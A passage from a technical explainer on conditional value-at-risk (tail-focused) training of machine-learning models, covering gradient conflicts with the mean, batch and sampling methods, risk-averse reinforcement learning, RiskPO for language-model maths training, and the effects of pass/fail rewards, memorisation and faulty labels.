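−η { α|g_tail|² + (1 − α) g_rest·g_tail }

The dot product g_rest·g_tail is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. The mean falls if

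α|g_tail|² + (1 − α) g_rest·g_tail > 0

The first term is the improvement on the tail, which contributes little to the mean when α is small. The second is the effect outside the tail.

If the two gradients are equally long, the mean improves only if the cosine of the angle between them is greater than −α/(1 − α), which is about −0.11 at α = 0.1 and −0.01 at α = 0.01. With a narrow tail, the step must therefore lower the loss on the other prompts or barely raise it. Suppose a step lowers the average loss in the tail by 1 and raises it elsewhere by 0.05. The mean then falls by 0.055 at α = 0.1 but rises by about 0.04 at α = 0.01.

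In practice the gradients may differ in length, and those from ordinary prompts are often short when the model already does well on them. This loosens the condition. If g_tail is ten times as long as g_rest, the limit at α = 0.01 becomes −0.10, and at α = 0.1 every angle satisfies the condition.

The condition is also symmetric, so when the gradients of the mean and of CVaR have a positive dot product, a small training step on either objective lowers both. The two methods may therefore make similar progress early in training, when most changes help most prompts.

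Once average training has reached a minimum, however, the gradient of the mean is zero, so a small tail-training step leaves the mean unchanged to first order. If g_tail is not zero, CVaR falls in proportion to the distance moved, while the mean typically rises only with the square of that distance. The first improvements in the tail therefore raise the mean less than later ones do, which is one reason to consider objectives that mix CVaR with the mean.

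*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for a related objective, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a prompt is correct. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, training on pass@k multiplies that prompt's gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 8, this weight is 3.8 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. Prompt-level CVaR uses a simpler weight, 1/α inside the tail and 0 outside it.

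On any single prompt, a step that raises pass@k also raises the chance of success in one attempt. The two can conflict only because all prompts share parameters. Barakat and colleagues measure how well each prompt's gradient aligns with the gradient of the overall single-attempt success rate. If the weighted average of this alignment is negative, a small step on pass@k lowers that success rate. Inserting the CVaR weights into their formula gives the condition above. They cite code-generation experiments by Walder and Karkhanis in which training on pass@k reduced single-attempt success. The measurements for CVaR itself come from the fine-tuning experiments discussed later.

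### Shared remedies and competition for capacity

Training on the tail can also lower the mean loss when a model fails on hard and ordinary prompts for the same reason. For example, a model that makes arithmetic mistakes will make them more often in long calculations than in short ones. Training on the long calculations improves the arithmetic in both, so the gradients from the two kinds of prompts point in similar directions.

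Average and worst-case performance conflict when a change that improves performance on hard prompts reduces it on ordinary ones. Imagine a model with one adjustable number θ, which sets how cautious its answers are. For 90% of prompts, the best value is 0 and the loss is θ². For the other 10%, the best value is 1 and the loss is (1 − θ)². The table shows the mean loss and the CVaR at α = 0.1.

| θ | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
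|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Average training ends at θ = 0.1 and tail training at θ = 0.5. Starting from θ = 0, tail training lowers both the mean and CVaR until θ reaches 0.1. From there, raising θ to 0.2 lowers CVaR by 0.17 and raises the mean by only 0.01. Raising θ from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers CVaR by 0.11 and raises the mean by 0.07.

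The conflict exists only because the model must use a single number for both kinds of prompt. Extra capacity removes this kind of conflict if the model can tell which prompts need caution, because it could then use a separate value for each kind and bring both losses to zero.

A model can perform poorly on rare prompts even when it has enough capacity to handle them. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show that when a task has a majority and a minority group, training on the average loss can learn mainly the majority's traits and neglect features specific to the minority. They also derive a minimum for the additional training needed to correct this. In such cases, giving the rare examples more weight may help the model learn features that it has the capacity to learn but has not yet learned.

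Giving the minority group more weight can also hurt the majority in a model that has enough parameters to fit all its training data. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) finds that equal weights give the lowest error on new data from the majority group but a far from optimal error on the worst group. Weights that favour the minority reduce the worst group's error but increase the majority's.

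Even for the worst group's own loss, the worst group is not always the best one to train on. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, compared two methods. Group-DRO trains at each step on the group with the highest loss, which corresponds to CVaR over groups with α near 0. Their own method favours the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups. They trained simple classifiers on three artificial datasets, each with three groups:

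- Noisy labels: one of the two large groups had 20% of its training labels flipped. Its loss stayed the highest, so Group-DRO trained only on that group.
- Related tasks: each group had a slightly different correct rule, and the middle group's rule was the best compromise. Group-DRO divided its training between the two outer groups, one of which had only two examples.
- Misleading feature: one feature matched the label in a large group and contradicted it in a small one. In the remaining group it was only weakly related to the label. Group-DRO trained on the first two, and the other method mostly on the third.

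The table shows the test loss of the worst group, averaged over six runs.

| Dataset | Group-DRO | Training on the group that helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Related tasks | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Misleading feature | 0.70 | 0.43 |

In the noisy dataset, as with the garbled sentences in the previous section, some of the highest losses came from faulty examples. In the other two, focusing on the highest losses put much of the weight on a few examples, when training on a larger group could have brought the same improvement with less noise. Piratla and colleagues designed these datasets to produce such failures, so the results do not show how common they are. They do show that a high loss identifies where a model needs to improve, but that other examples may be more useful for training.

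## How models are trained on CVaR, and what a small tail fraction costs

Training on the tail requires knowing which examples are in it, and these can change whenever the model does. Computing the loss on every example before each step would be far too slow on a large dataset, so each step uses a small random batch instead. This works well for training on the average loss, because the mean loss of a random batch equals, on average, the mean loss of the full dataset. A batch estimates the tail less reliably, especially when the tail is narrow.

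### Keeping the worst examples in each batch

The simplest method treats each batch as if it were the whole dataset. It computes the loss on all n examples in the batch, keeps the αn examples with the highest losses, and takes a training step using the average of their gradients. Levy, Carmon and colleagues analyse this method in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) and note that Kawaguchi and Lu had proposed essentially the same one without relating it to CVaR.

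At α = 0.05, a batch of 64 examples contains 3.2 tail examples on average. Each training step therefore depends on about three examples, and each of them has about 20 times the weight it would have in training on the average loss.

| Tail fraction α | Tail examples in a batch of 64 | Batches of 64 with no tail example | Batch size for 64 tail examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0% | 64 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.1% | 640 |
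| 0.05 | 3.2 | 4% | 1,280 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 53% | 6,400 |

With a batch size of 64, the method trains on only the worst example in each batch once α is below 1/64 (about 0.016), so reducing α further changes nothing.

With so few examples per step, the gradient varies a lot from batch to batch. Levy and colleagues prove that its variance is at most of order 1/(αn), compared with 1/n for average training. At α = 0.05, CVaR training therefore needs a batch of about 1,280 to match the noise level of average training with a batch of 64.

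The method also underestimates the tail. The ten prompts from the first section have a CVaR of 12 at α = 0.2. If batches of five are drawn from them with replacement, the tail of each batch is its single highest loss. Because 59% of batches do not include the prompt with a loss of 16, these highest losses average only 9.7. Drawing more batches does not close the gap, but larger batches narrow it. In the threshold formula, the method picks the best t for each batch separately, which gives a lower average than using a single t for all batches.

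For losses between 0 and B, Levy and colleagues prove that this bias is at most of order B/√(αn). Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore requires batches ten times as large to keep the same bound. This rate cannot be improved when every loss is either 0 or B, as with success or failure. If the distribution of losses has no gaps or sparse stretches, the bias shrinks as 1/n for any α.

In their experiments, the bias did much less harm than the worst-case bound allows. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using CVaR and two related robust objectives. One task was to recognise digits in a set of 60,000 handwritten images and 600 typed ones, and the other was to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. With batches of more than 10 examples, training nearly always ended close to the best possible value. The batch estimates were still too low, but the parameters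 that minimised them were close to those that minimised the true objective. Training with batches of 50 to 5,000 examples took 9 to 36 times less computation than using the full dataset at each step.

Levy and colleagues report the benefits for all three objectives together. Compared with training on the average loss, robust training lowered the loss on the worst group of digits by 17.5–27%, with little increase in the mean loss. On ImageNet, the loss on the ten worst classes fell by 5–10% and accuracy on them rose by about 4 percentage points, but the mean loss rose by up to 10% and average accuracy fell by about 1 point.

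### Learning the threshold alongside the model

Adjusting the t of the threshold formula together with the model carries information about the tail from one batch to the next. With one example per step and a step size of s for the threshold, the rule is:

- If the loss is at or below t, the model stays the same and t falls by s.
- If the loss is above t, the model takes a step on that example's gradient multiplied by 1/α, and t rises by s(1/α − 1).

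At α = 0.05 and learning rate s, a training example raises the threshold t by 19s if its loss is above t and lowers it by s otherwise. These steps balance when 5% of examples have losses above t, so t settles near the value-at-risk (VaR). A single randomly drawn example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of this joint objective over t and the model parameters.

The drawback of a 5% tail fraction is that 95% of examples leave the model unchanged, while the other 5% produce gradients 20 times their normal size. If the loss threshold t is too low, more than 5% of examples exceed it, and all of their gradients are multiplied by 20. If t is too high, the model learns almost nothing until t comes down.

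Levy and colleagues compare how many single-example gradients each method needs to get within ε of the lowest possible CVaR. Their results are for convex losses and omit constant factors.

| | Gradients needed | Relative to average training at α = 0.05 | At α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training (for the mean) | 1/ε² | 1 | 1 |
| Best batch-based methods | 1/(αε²) | 20 | 100 |
| Learned threshold | 1/(α²ε²) | 400 | 10,000 |

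The learned threshold has the weaker guarantee because, in the worst case, every gradient is 1/α times its normal length, and the number of steps in the standard bound grows with the square of that length. The simple batch method achieves the guarantee in the middle row only under extra conditions on the losses. A more elaborate version achieves it without those conditions by combining batches of different sizes, which removes most of the bias. However, its gradients are noisier, which made it slower in the experiments.

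Levy and colleagues also prove that no method that draws its examples at random can beat 1/(αε²) in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The factor of 1/α comes from having to wait for tail examples to appear by chance.

### Sampling hard examples more often

AdaCVaR, the algorithm of Curi and colleagues, looks for tail examples actively. It turns the reweighting form of CVaR into a game between a learner, which adjusts the model to lower the loss, and a sampler, which adjusts the probability of drawing each example to raise it. The sampler may draw no example more than 1/α times as often as uniform sampling would. Each round has four steps:

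1. The sampler draws an example according to its current probabilities, which start out equal.
2. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step on that example.
3. The sampler multiplies the example's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss divided by its probability. The division makes up for the fact that some examples rarely come up.
4. The sampler converts all the weights back into probabilities that respect the limit.

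For the last step, Curi and colleagues use a determinantal point process, which here randomly chooses αN examples from a dataset of N. The weights determine each example's chance of being in this subset, and dividing that chance by αN gives the example's probability of being drawn next. Since the chance is at most 1, the probability is at most 1/(αN), which is the limit. With a suitable approximation, the time per draw grows only with the logarithm of N.

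On the ten prompts at α = 0.2, the sampler starts by drawing each prompt 10% of the time. If the losses stayed fixed, it would end up drawing each of the two worst prompts about half the time. Training therefore starts by minimizing the average loss and gradually shifts to the tail. Gradients keep their normal size because the sampler draws hard examples more often instead of giving them a larger weight.

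Curi and colleagues prove that after T steps, CVaR on the training data exceeds its lowest possible value by at most about √(N log N / T), plus any error in the learner's optimisation. This bound does not contain 1/α. Levy and colleagues' lower bound does not apply because AdaCVaR chooses which examples to draw. But the number of steps needed grows with the dataset size N, since the sampler has to learn a separate weight for each example. Those weights are of little use if most examples appear only once in training.

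Curi and colleagues measured CVaR at α = 0.01 in their experiments on linear models. AdaCVaR had a lower test CVaR than training on the average loss on all eight classification datasets and all six regression datasets. Its mean loss was higher on seven of the classification datasets and equal on the eighth. In the most extreme regression case, CVaR fell from 9.95 to 2.32 while the mean loss rose from 0.30 to 0.58.

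The table shows three classification results, the first two for linear models and the last for a deep network that classifies small photographs. Curi and colleagues do not state the α they used for the deep network.

| Dataset | Measure | Average training | Learned threshold | AdaCVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | Accuracy | 85% | 71% | 85% |
| | Mean loss | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
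| | CVaR | 3.13 | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| Spambase (emails) | Accuracy | 92% | 81% | 90% |
| | Mean loss | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| | CVaR | 5.23 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Accuracy | 94% | 59% | 94% |
| | Mean loss | 0.24 | 1.32 | 0.25 |
| | CVaR | 2.49 | 2.02 | 2.36 |

On Adult, training with the learned threshold ended near the uniform solution described in the previous section, which for two classes has a loss of 0.693 on every example. On the six regression datasets, which have no such solution, the learned threshold did about as well as AdaCVaR, and each method had the lower CVaR on three.

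For the deep network, AdaCVaR improved CVaR only slightly over average training. It was much easier to optimise than the learned threshold, whose large gradients often caused numerical overflow, so Curi and colleagues had to reduce its learning rate considerably. In one comparison, AdaCVaR reached 85% training accuracy after 7 passes over the data and average training reached it after 9, while the learned threshold never exceeded 70%.

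Curi and colleagues also tested whether tail training helps when the mix of classes differs between training and test data. They altered the training sets so that the class more common in the test data made up only 10% of the training data, and trained at α = 0.1. AdaCVaR had or tied for the highest accuracy on seven of eight datasets. On a dataset of gene sequences, it reached 84%, compared with 50% for average training. When they balanced the classes by repeating examples of the rarer one, average training reached 61% and AdaCVaR 89%. Unlike balancing, AdaCVaR doesn't require class labels or a reasonable guess about the test data.

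### How much data a narrow tail needs

Better sampling can find the tail examples in a dataset, but it cannot add new ones. The bound of Curi and colleagues mentioned in the previous section shows how much data a small α takes. With N training examples and a choice among M possible models, CVaR on the training data differs from the true CVaR, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

(1/α) √(log(2M/δ) / N)

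for all the models at once. To keep this bound the same while reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01, a developer needs 100 times as much data.

Their proof gives a more favourable bound on the error that matters most to a developer, where the true CVaR is higher than the CVaR on the training data. That error is at most √(5 log(6M/δ) / (αN)), which grows only as 1/√α, so keeping the bound the same when α is ten times smaller takes ten times as much data. The table shows both bounds for 1,000 models, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

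| Tail fraction α | Bound on the error in either direction | Bound on how far the true CVaR exceeds the training CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.24 |

At α = 0.01, the first bound is useless because losses are at most 1. The second is still somewhat informative, but it requires a known upper limit on losses. Extreme value theory can extrapolate from moderately bad losses to worse ones, but only with further assumptions about the shape of the tail.

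### Reinforcement learning on the worst episodes

In reinforcement learning, the training data come from the policy's own behaviour. The policy runs through many episodes, which are complete attempts at a task, and the total reward of an episode is its return. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes the actions from high-return episodes more likely. In 2015 Tamar and colleagues derived a version for CVaR, which became a standard baseline:

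1. Run N episodes and record their returns.
2. Find the threshold q at the edge of the lowest fraction α of returns.
3. For each episode with a return R at or below q, change the policy in proportion to R − q along the gradient of the log-probability of the episode's actions, and divide the total by αN.

The estimate, like the one from the batch method for losses, is biased because q comes from the batch itself. The bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N if returns vary continuously.

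The factor R − q is never positive, so this method only makes actions less likely. Probability then moves to other actions, but the method doesn't use information about which of them led to high returns.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, show that training on a small tail fraction can stop learning altogether. In their maze, an agent gains 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes, and when the guard is there the agent loses another 32 points on average. The long path avoids this zone. The short path has a higher mean return than the long path but a lower CVaR at α = 0.05.

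With 400 episodes per step, the CVaR method learned from only the worst 20. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes, but none of these were among the worst 20. In most steps, the worst episodes were those where the agent wandered until it had lost all 32 points. These episodes all had a return of −32, so R − q was zero for each one and the policy did not change.

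Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". It occurs when more than a fraction α of episodes share the lowest return. If that share is β and each training step uses N episodes, the probability of escaping within m steps is at most m·exp(−2N(β − α)²). With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, this probability is below one in ten million even after a million steps. The problem is likely wherever rewards take only a few values, as when a checker marks each attempt right or wrong.

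### Lowering the tail fraction during training

One remedy is to start at α = 1, where training uses every episode, and then narrow the tail. Greenberg and colleagues lowered α linearly over the first 80% of training and kept it at its target for the rest. In the maze, with 250 training steps and a target of 0.05, α was about 0.53 after 100 steps and reached 0.05 after 200.

This schedule alone failed in the maze. While α was large, the short path gave the better average return, so the agent learned it and did not switch to the long path later. Starting from a policy trained to maximize average return led to the same outcome.

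Greenberg and colleagues therefore added a second mechanism, which identifies the training conditions that lead to the lowest returns and makes them more frequent. In the maze, the guard appeared more often and charged more, while 20% of episodes kept the original conditions as a reference. This mechanism also failed on its own, because with α fixed at 0.05 the successful episodes were still excluded. Only the combination, which they call CeSoR, learned the long path. The schedule let the agent learn from successes, and the harder conditions let it distinguish which successes were safe.

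Sampling hard conditions more often also makes the gradient less noisy when α is small. Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing episodes directly from the tail would cut the gradient's variance to at most α times its usual value, which would make up for the data that CVaR training discards. Their sampler can only approximate this because it controls an episode's conditions, not its outcome.

They tested the combination on two further tasks, both at α = 0.01:

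- In a driving game, the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse than average training even on CVaR. CeSoR kept a larger distance from the car ahead and had none of the rare accidents that occurred with average training.
- In a task of allocating servers to user requests, the standard CVaR method kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR kept five and added more when demand peaked, which gave it a better CVaR at a smaller cost to the mean.

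Training on the tail with too little information can therefore lead to worse tail performance than ordinary training. These policies were very small, with at most 32 units in their middle layer, and the method requires that the developer can control the environment's conditions. In risk-averse RLHF, the closest equivalent would be controlling the mix of prompts.

### Finding the threshold before fine-tuning

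*Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) avoids a moving threshold by calculating its final value in advance. The method is for flow and diffusion models, which turn random noise into images or other outputs.

Their method relies on a penalty that fine-tuning often includes to keep a model close to its original version. The penalty is a strength λ multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' output distributions differ. For any reward r, the best model under this penalty is known to be the original model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/λ) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

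For the lower tail, the threshold formula replaces r with −(t − r)₊/α. This substitute reward is zero for outputs that score at least t. Below t, it falls by 1/α for each point of reward, or by 5 at α = 0.2. Inserting it into the known solution gives the best value of the objective for each threshold:

F(t) = t + λ log E₀[ exp( −(t − r)₊ / (αλ) ) ]

Here E₀ is the mean over outputs of the original model. The method, called tail-aware flow fine-tuning (TFFT), therefore has two stages:

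1. Generate outputs from the original model, score them, and find the t that maximises F(t). There is only one maximum, and the search needs no fine-tuning.
2. Fine-tune the model once with the substitute reward at that t, using any standard method for this penalty.

The threshold from the first stage is the VaR of the ideal fine-tuned model, not of the original one. A small error in the threshold causes at most a proportional error in the target distribution, measured by KL divergence. An earlier method, Flow Density Control, updates the threshold between several fine-tuning runs, which multiplies the compute needed.

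Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 at α = 0.2, with ImageReward, a model of human preferences, as the reward. Each method had 82 GPU hours.

| | Mean reward | CVaR at α = 0.2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.271 | −1.147 | 0.350 |
| Average-reward fine-tuning | 0.852 | −0.370 | 0.306 |
| Flow Density Control (two runs) | 0.633 | −0.604 | 0.321 |
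| TFFT | 0.850 | −0.306 | 0.289 |

TFFT had the best lower tail and practically the same mean as average-reward fine-tuning. But average-reward fine-tuning achieved 92% of TFFT's improvement in CVaR over the original model. The remaining difference of 0.064 is about twice the uncertainty that Wang and colleagues report for each value, which is roughly 0.03. The uncertainty of the means is about 0.06, so a small loss in average quality could have gone unnoticed. Diversity fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the removal of varied but poor images.

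The TFFT experiments tested the lower tail only at α = 0.2, which is large compared with the values in the reinforcement-learning experiments. Calculating the threshold in advance makes it stable, but fine-tuning still gets its reward signal only from outputs that score below it. In the ideal fine-tuned model, a fraction α of all outputs fall below the threshold, so a small α leaves TFFT with as few informative examples as the batch methods.

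## When training on the tail cannot improve it

Even with enough data and a good optimiser, training on the tail may fail to improve it. This can happen when answers are either right or wrong, when the model has memorised its training examples, or when much of the tail consists of faulty examples.

### Pass/fail scores

Suppose a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, and its loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its mean loss is then its error rate e, and

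CVaR at α = min(1, e/α)

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof for a finite dataset. If the error rate e is at least the tail fraction α, errors fill the whole tail and CVaR is 1. If e is smaller, the tail contains all the errors and its other losses are 0, so its average loss is e/α. For example, a classifier with an error rate of 6% has a CVaR of 0.6 at α = 0.1 and of 1 at α = 0.05.

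Since min(1, e/α) never falls as e rises, the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR at every α. If its error rate is below α, the same classifiers minimize both objectives. If every available classifier has an error rate of α or more, they all have a CVaR of 1, so CVaR cannot rank them. Hu and colleagues proved a similar result in 2018 for other distributionally robust objectives.

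The result applies to the score used for evaluation, but training usually minimises a smoother loss that also depends on how much probability the model gives the right answer. Tail training and average training can therefore produce different classifiers, and either may make fewer errors. The one with fewer errors never has a higher CVaR of the error, so there is no trade-off between average error and CVaR.

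Zhai and colleagues warn that the lowest CVaR does not guarantee the lowest worst-group loss. Suppose one group makes up 20% of the data. Classifier A has an error rate of 8%, with all its errors in that group, and classifier B has an error rate of 9%, spread evenly across the data. At α = 0.2, CVaR is 0.40 for A and 0.45 for B, so minimising CVaR selects A, even though A is wrong on 40% of the group and B on only 9%.

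### Choosing between models at random

The equivalence no longer holds if the classifier's answers are random, because its expected loss on an example can then lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a system that picks one of five classifiers at random for each input. Each classifier is right on 90% of the data, and on any given example at least four of the five are right.

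At most one classifier is wrong on any example, so together their errors cover half the data. The system fails with probability 0.2 on that half and never on the other. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore 0.2, compared with 1 for each classifier alone, but its error rate is still 10%.

More generally, a randomised classifier's CVaR is never higher than that of a deterministic classifier with the same error rate e. CVaR is an average loss over reweighted examples, and no example's weight grows by a factor of more than 1/α, so CVaR is at most e/α. It is also at most 1, because no failure probability exceeds 1. The deterministic classifier's CVaR equals the smaller of these two limits.

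This calculation averages over the random choice before taking the tail. If each answer counts separately, 10% of answers are still wrong and CVaR at α = 0.1 is still 1. Randomising spreads the same number of errors over more examples, so nobody is certain to get a wrong answer. One drawback, which Zhai and colleagues point out, is that people can try again until they get the answer they want, such as approval for a credit card. In the five-classifier example, a majority vote would be better than randomising because it is right every time.

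To build such mixtures, Zhai and colleagues use boosting, which trains a series of models and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Their algorithm, α-AdaLPBoost, works as follows:

1. Train a model on the weighted data, starting with equal weights.
2. Multiply the weight of each example it got wrong by a fixed factor, rescale the weights to sum to 1, and repeat.
3. Choose the probability of using each model so that CVaR of the error on validation data is as low as possible.

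Only the last step depends on α, so one set of models serves every tail fraction.

They tested the algorithm on a dataset for predicting whether defendants reoffend (COMPAS), photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), training 50 or 100 models on each. At small α, the mixture had a much lower test CVaR than a single model trained to minimize average loss. At large α, the two were nearly equal because the algorithm put almost all the probability on the first model. On the CIFAR datasets, the mixture's average error was mostly between those of the single model and an equal mixture of all the boosted models.

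Most of the benefit came within the first 30 models, which took three to six times as long to train as a single model. But Zhai and colleagues did not compare boosting with a random mixture of ordinarily trained models. Such a mixture would also spread its errors over more examples, so the experiments do not show how much of the gain came from focusing on hard examples. They also observe that improving the tail lowered accuracy on the majority group.

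### Right-or-wrong rewards for language models

Language models that sample their responses are randomised in this sense. Whether tail training then differs from average training depends on what the tail consists of:

- Pair-level CVaR is min(1, overall failure rate/α), so it ranks models just as the average does.
- Response-level CVaR is the average over prompts of min(1, failure rate on the prompt/α). At α = 0.05, reducing the failure rate on a prompt from 50% to 30% changes nothing, because the value is 1 in both cases. Reducing it from 4% to 2% lowers the value from 0.8 to 0.4. Training on this objective therefore neglects the prompts on which the model fails most.
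- Prompt-level CVaR is the average failure rate on the worst fraction α of prompts. It can improve even if the overall failure rate stays the same.

If the model always gives its most likely answer, each prompt's failure rate is 0 or 1, so prompt-level CVaR also reduces to the pass/fail formula.

Prompt-level training is still difficult in practice because the model learns least from the hardest questions. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method for maximising mean reward, samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's mean. If all the responses are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With ten responses per question, this happens 90% of the time if the model's chance of success is 1%, and 35% if it is 10%.

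CVaR policy-gradient training has a similar problem, the blindness to success described in the previous section, whenever more than a fraction α of all responses are wrong.

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids a tail in which every score is 0 by scoring questions in bundles. It samples ten responses to each of five questions and combines them into ten bundles, each with one response per question. A bundle's score is the number of correct responses, from 0 to 5. If the success rate is 50% on every question, half of all single responses score 0 but only 3% of bundles do, so there is some variation in the tail.

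The objective gives a weight of 1.5 to the lowest 20% of bundle scores, 1 to those between 20% and 80%, and 0 to the top 20%. It is a variant of CVaR, and can be written as

0.8 × CVaR at 0.8 + 0.1 × CVaR at 0.2

Most of the weight is therefore on a very broad tail. The algorithm maintains running estimates of the scores at the 20% and 80% points. If these are 1 and 4, for example, a response's training signal depends on its bundle's score as follows.

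| Bundle score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | −4.5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

All five responses in a bundle receive the same signal, so a correct response can be penalised for wrong answers to other questions. When all ten responses to a question are wrong, their signals differ only because of the other questions in their bundles, so bundling provides no information about which wrong answer was closest to correct. It can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which moves probability to answers the model has not sampled.

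Ren and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems and compared its results with those of GRPO and DAPO, a version of GRPO with several engineering changes. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Benchmark | GRPO | DAPO | RiskPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AMC | 56.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
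| MATH500 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| Minerva | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.6 | 40.6 | 41.2 |
| Average | 40.4 | 43.9 | 46.7 |

RiskPO had the highest score on every benchmark, but the average overstates its lead. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so its 13.3-point lead over GRPO is a difference of four problems. On the other four benchmarks, RiskPO led GRPO by an average of 2.7 points and DAPO by 1.7. Ren and colleagues give no error bars for these results. In separate experiments, RiskPO led GRPO by 1.0 point on code generation and 0.8 on geometry problems with images.

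During training, RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same mean reward, but RiskPO had a clearly higher average among the lowest rewards, which is what a tail objective should achieve. RiskPO's lead also grew when models had 8 or 16 attempts per problem. Ren and colleagues attribute this to entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different responses. Entropy falls when training reinforces responses that are already likely. GRPO's entropy collapsed early, while RiskPO, which gives the highest-scoring bundles no signal, kept it much higher.

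Tests on easier maths problems show how much depends on bundling. The average scores over two benchmarks were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.55 |
| RiskPO, one question per bundle | 65.80 |
| RiskPO, two questions | 67.20 |
| RiskPO, five questions | 68.25 |
| RiskPO, ten questions | 66.65 |

Without bundles, RiskPO scored below GRPO, which is consistent with pass/fail rewards providing little information in the tail. Large bundles were also worse, probably because many responses then share a single signal. With five questions per bundle, removing the extra weight on the lowest 20% reduced the average to 67.20, and doubling it reduced the average to 67.85.

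These differences are small, and Ren and colleagues did not test bundles with the ordinary mean reward. RiskPO also differs from GRPO in how it limits the size of its updates. The results are therefore better evidence for the whole method than for its tail objective alone.

### Memorised training data

A large network can often fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves its training losses close to zero even in the tail. If no loss exceeds 0.001, CVaR is at most 0.001 at every α, so training on the tail can barely reduce it.

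When even the highest training losses are near zero, concentrating on them still produces only a small gradient. For the usual logarithmic loss, a loss of 0.001 means the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%, and the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is proportional to the remaining 0.1%. Tail training at α = 0.1 multiplies this gradient by ten, but it is still only about a hundredth of the gradient in ordinary training from an example the model gets completely wrong.

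A model with equal losses on its training examples can have very unequal losses on new data. Suppose a rare group makes up 5% of the data, and the model has a loss of 0.001 on every training example. On new examples, its average loss might be 0.1 for the common group and 2 for the rare one. The true CVaR at α = 0.05 is then at least 2, but the training losses can't be used to identify the group with the higher loss because they are the same for both.

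Group-robust training minimises the loss of the worst group. According to Zhai and colleagues' summary of *Distributionally robust neural networks for group shifts* (Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), training no longer focuses on this robust objective once a classifier makes no errors on its training data.

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy is regularisation, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training data, commonly by penalising large parameters. If the model cannot fit everything, some training losses stay well above zero, and the objective determines which ones. Average training then favours common examples, because they contribute most to the mean, while group-robust or tail training favours those with the highest losses. Regularisation therefore makes the choice of objective matter again, but it does not protect rare groups by itself.

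Stopping training early has a similar effect, but the developer needs a rule for when to stop. *DORO* saved a model at regular intervals and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the worst group in a validation set. This requires group labels, which CVaR was supposed to make unnecessary. Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR on the validation set needs no group labels, but neither this rule nor the other label-free rules in the paper worked well.

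Held-out data can also help during training, because the errors on it still differ between examples when the training errors have disappeared. α-AdaLPBoost, for instance, uses the errors on validation examples to choose its mixture, except on COMPAS, which was too small to set any aside. However, a validation set has to contain enough tail cases for the chosen α.

Memorisation matters less for a language model that sees most of its text only once than for one that goes through a small fine-tuning dataset many times and can memorise all of it. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, the equivalent of a memorised dataset is a set of questions that the model always answers correctly. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from those questions, or from questions it always gets wrong.

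### A tail full of errors

Tail training makes sense only if a high loss indicates something the model should learn. This is not true of the garbled sentences and flipped labels in earlier sections. When a label is wrong, the loss rises as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer.

If a fraction ε of the examples are faulty and all have losses high enough to be in the tail, they make up a fraction ε/α of the tail, up to a maximum of 1.

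| Tail fraction α | Share of the tail if 0.5% of examples are faulty | Share if 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 100% |

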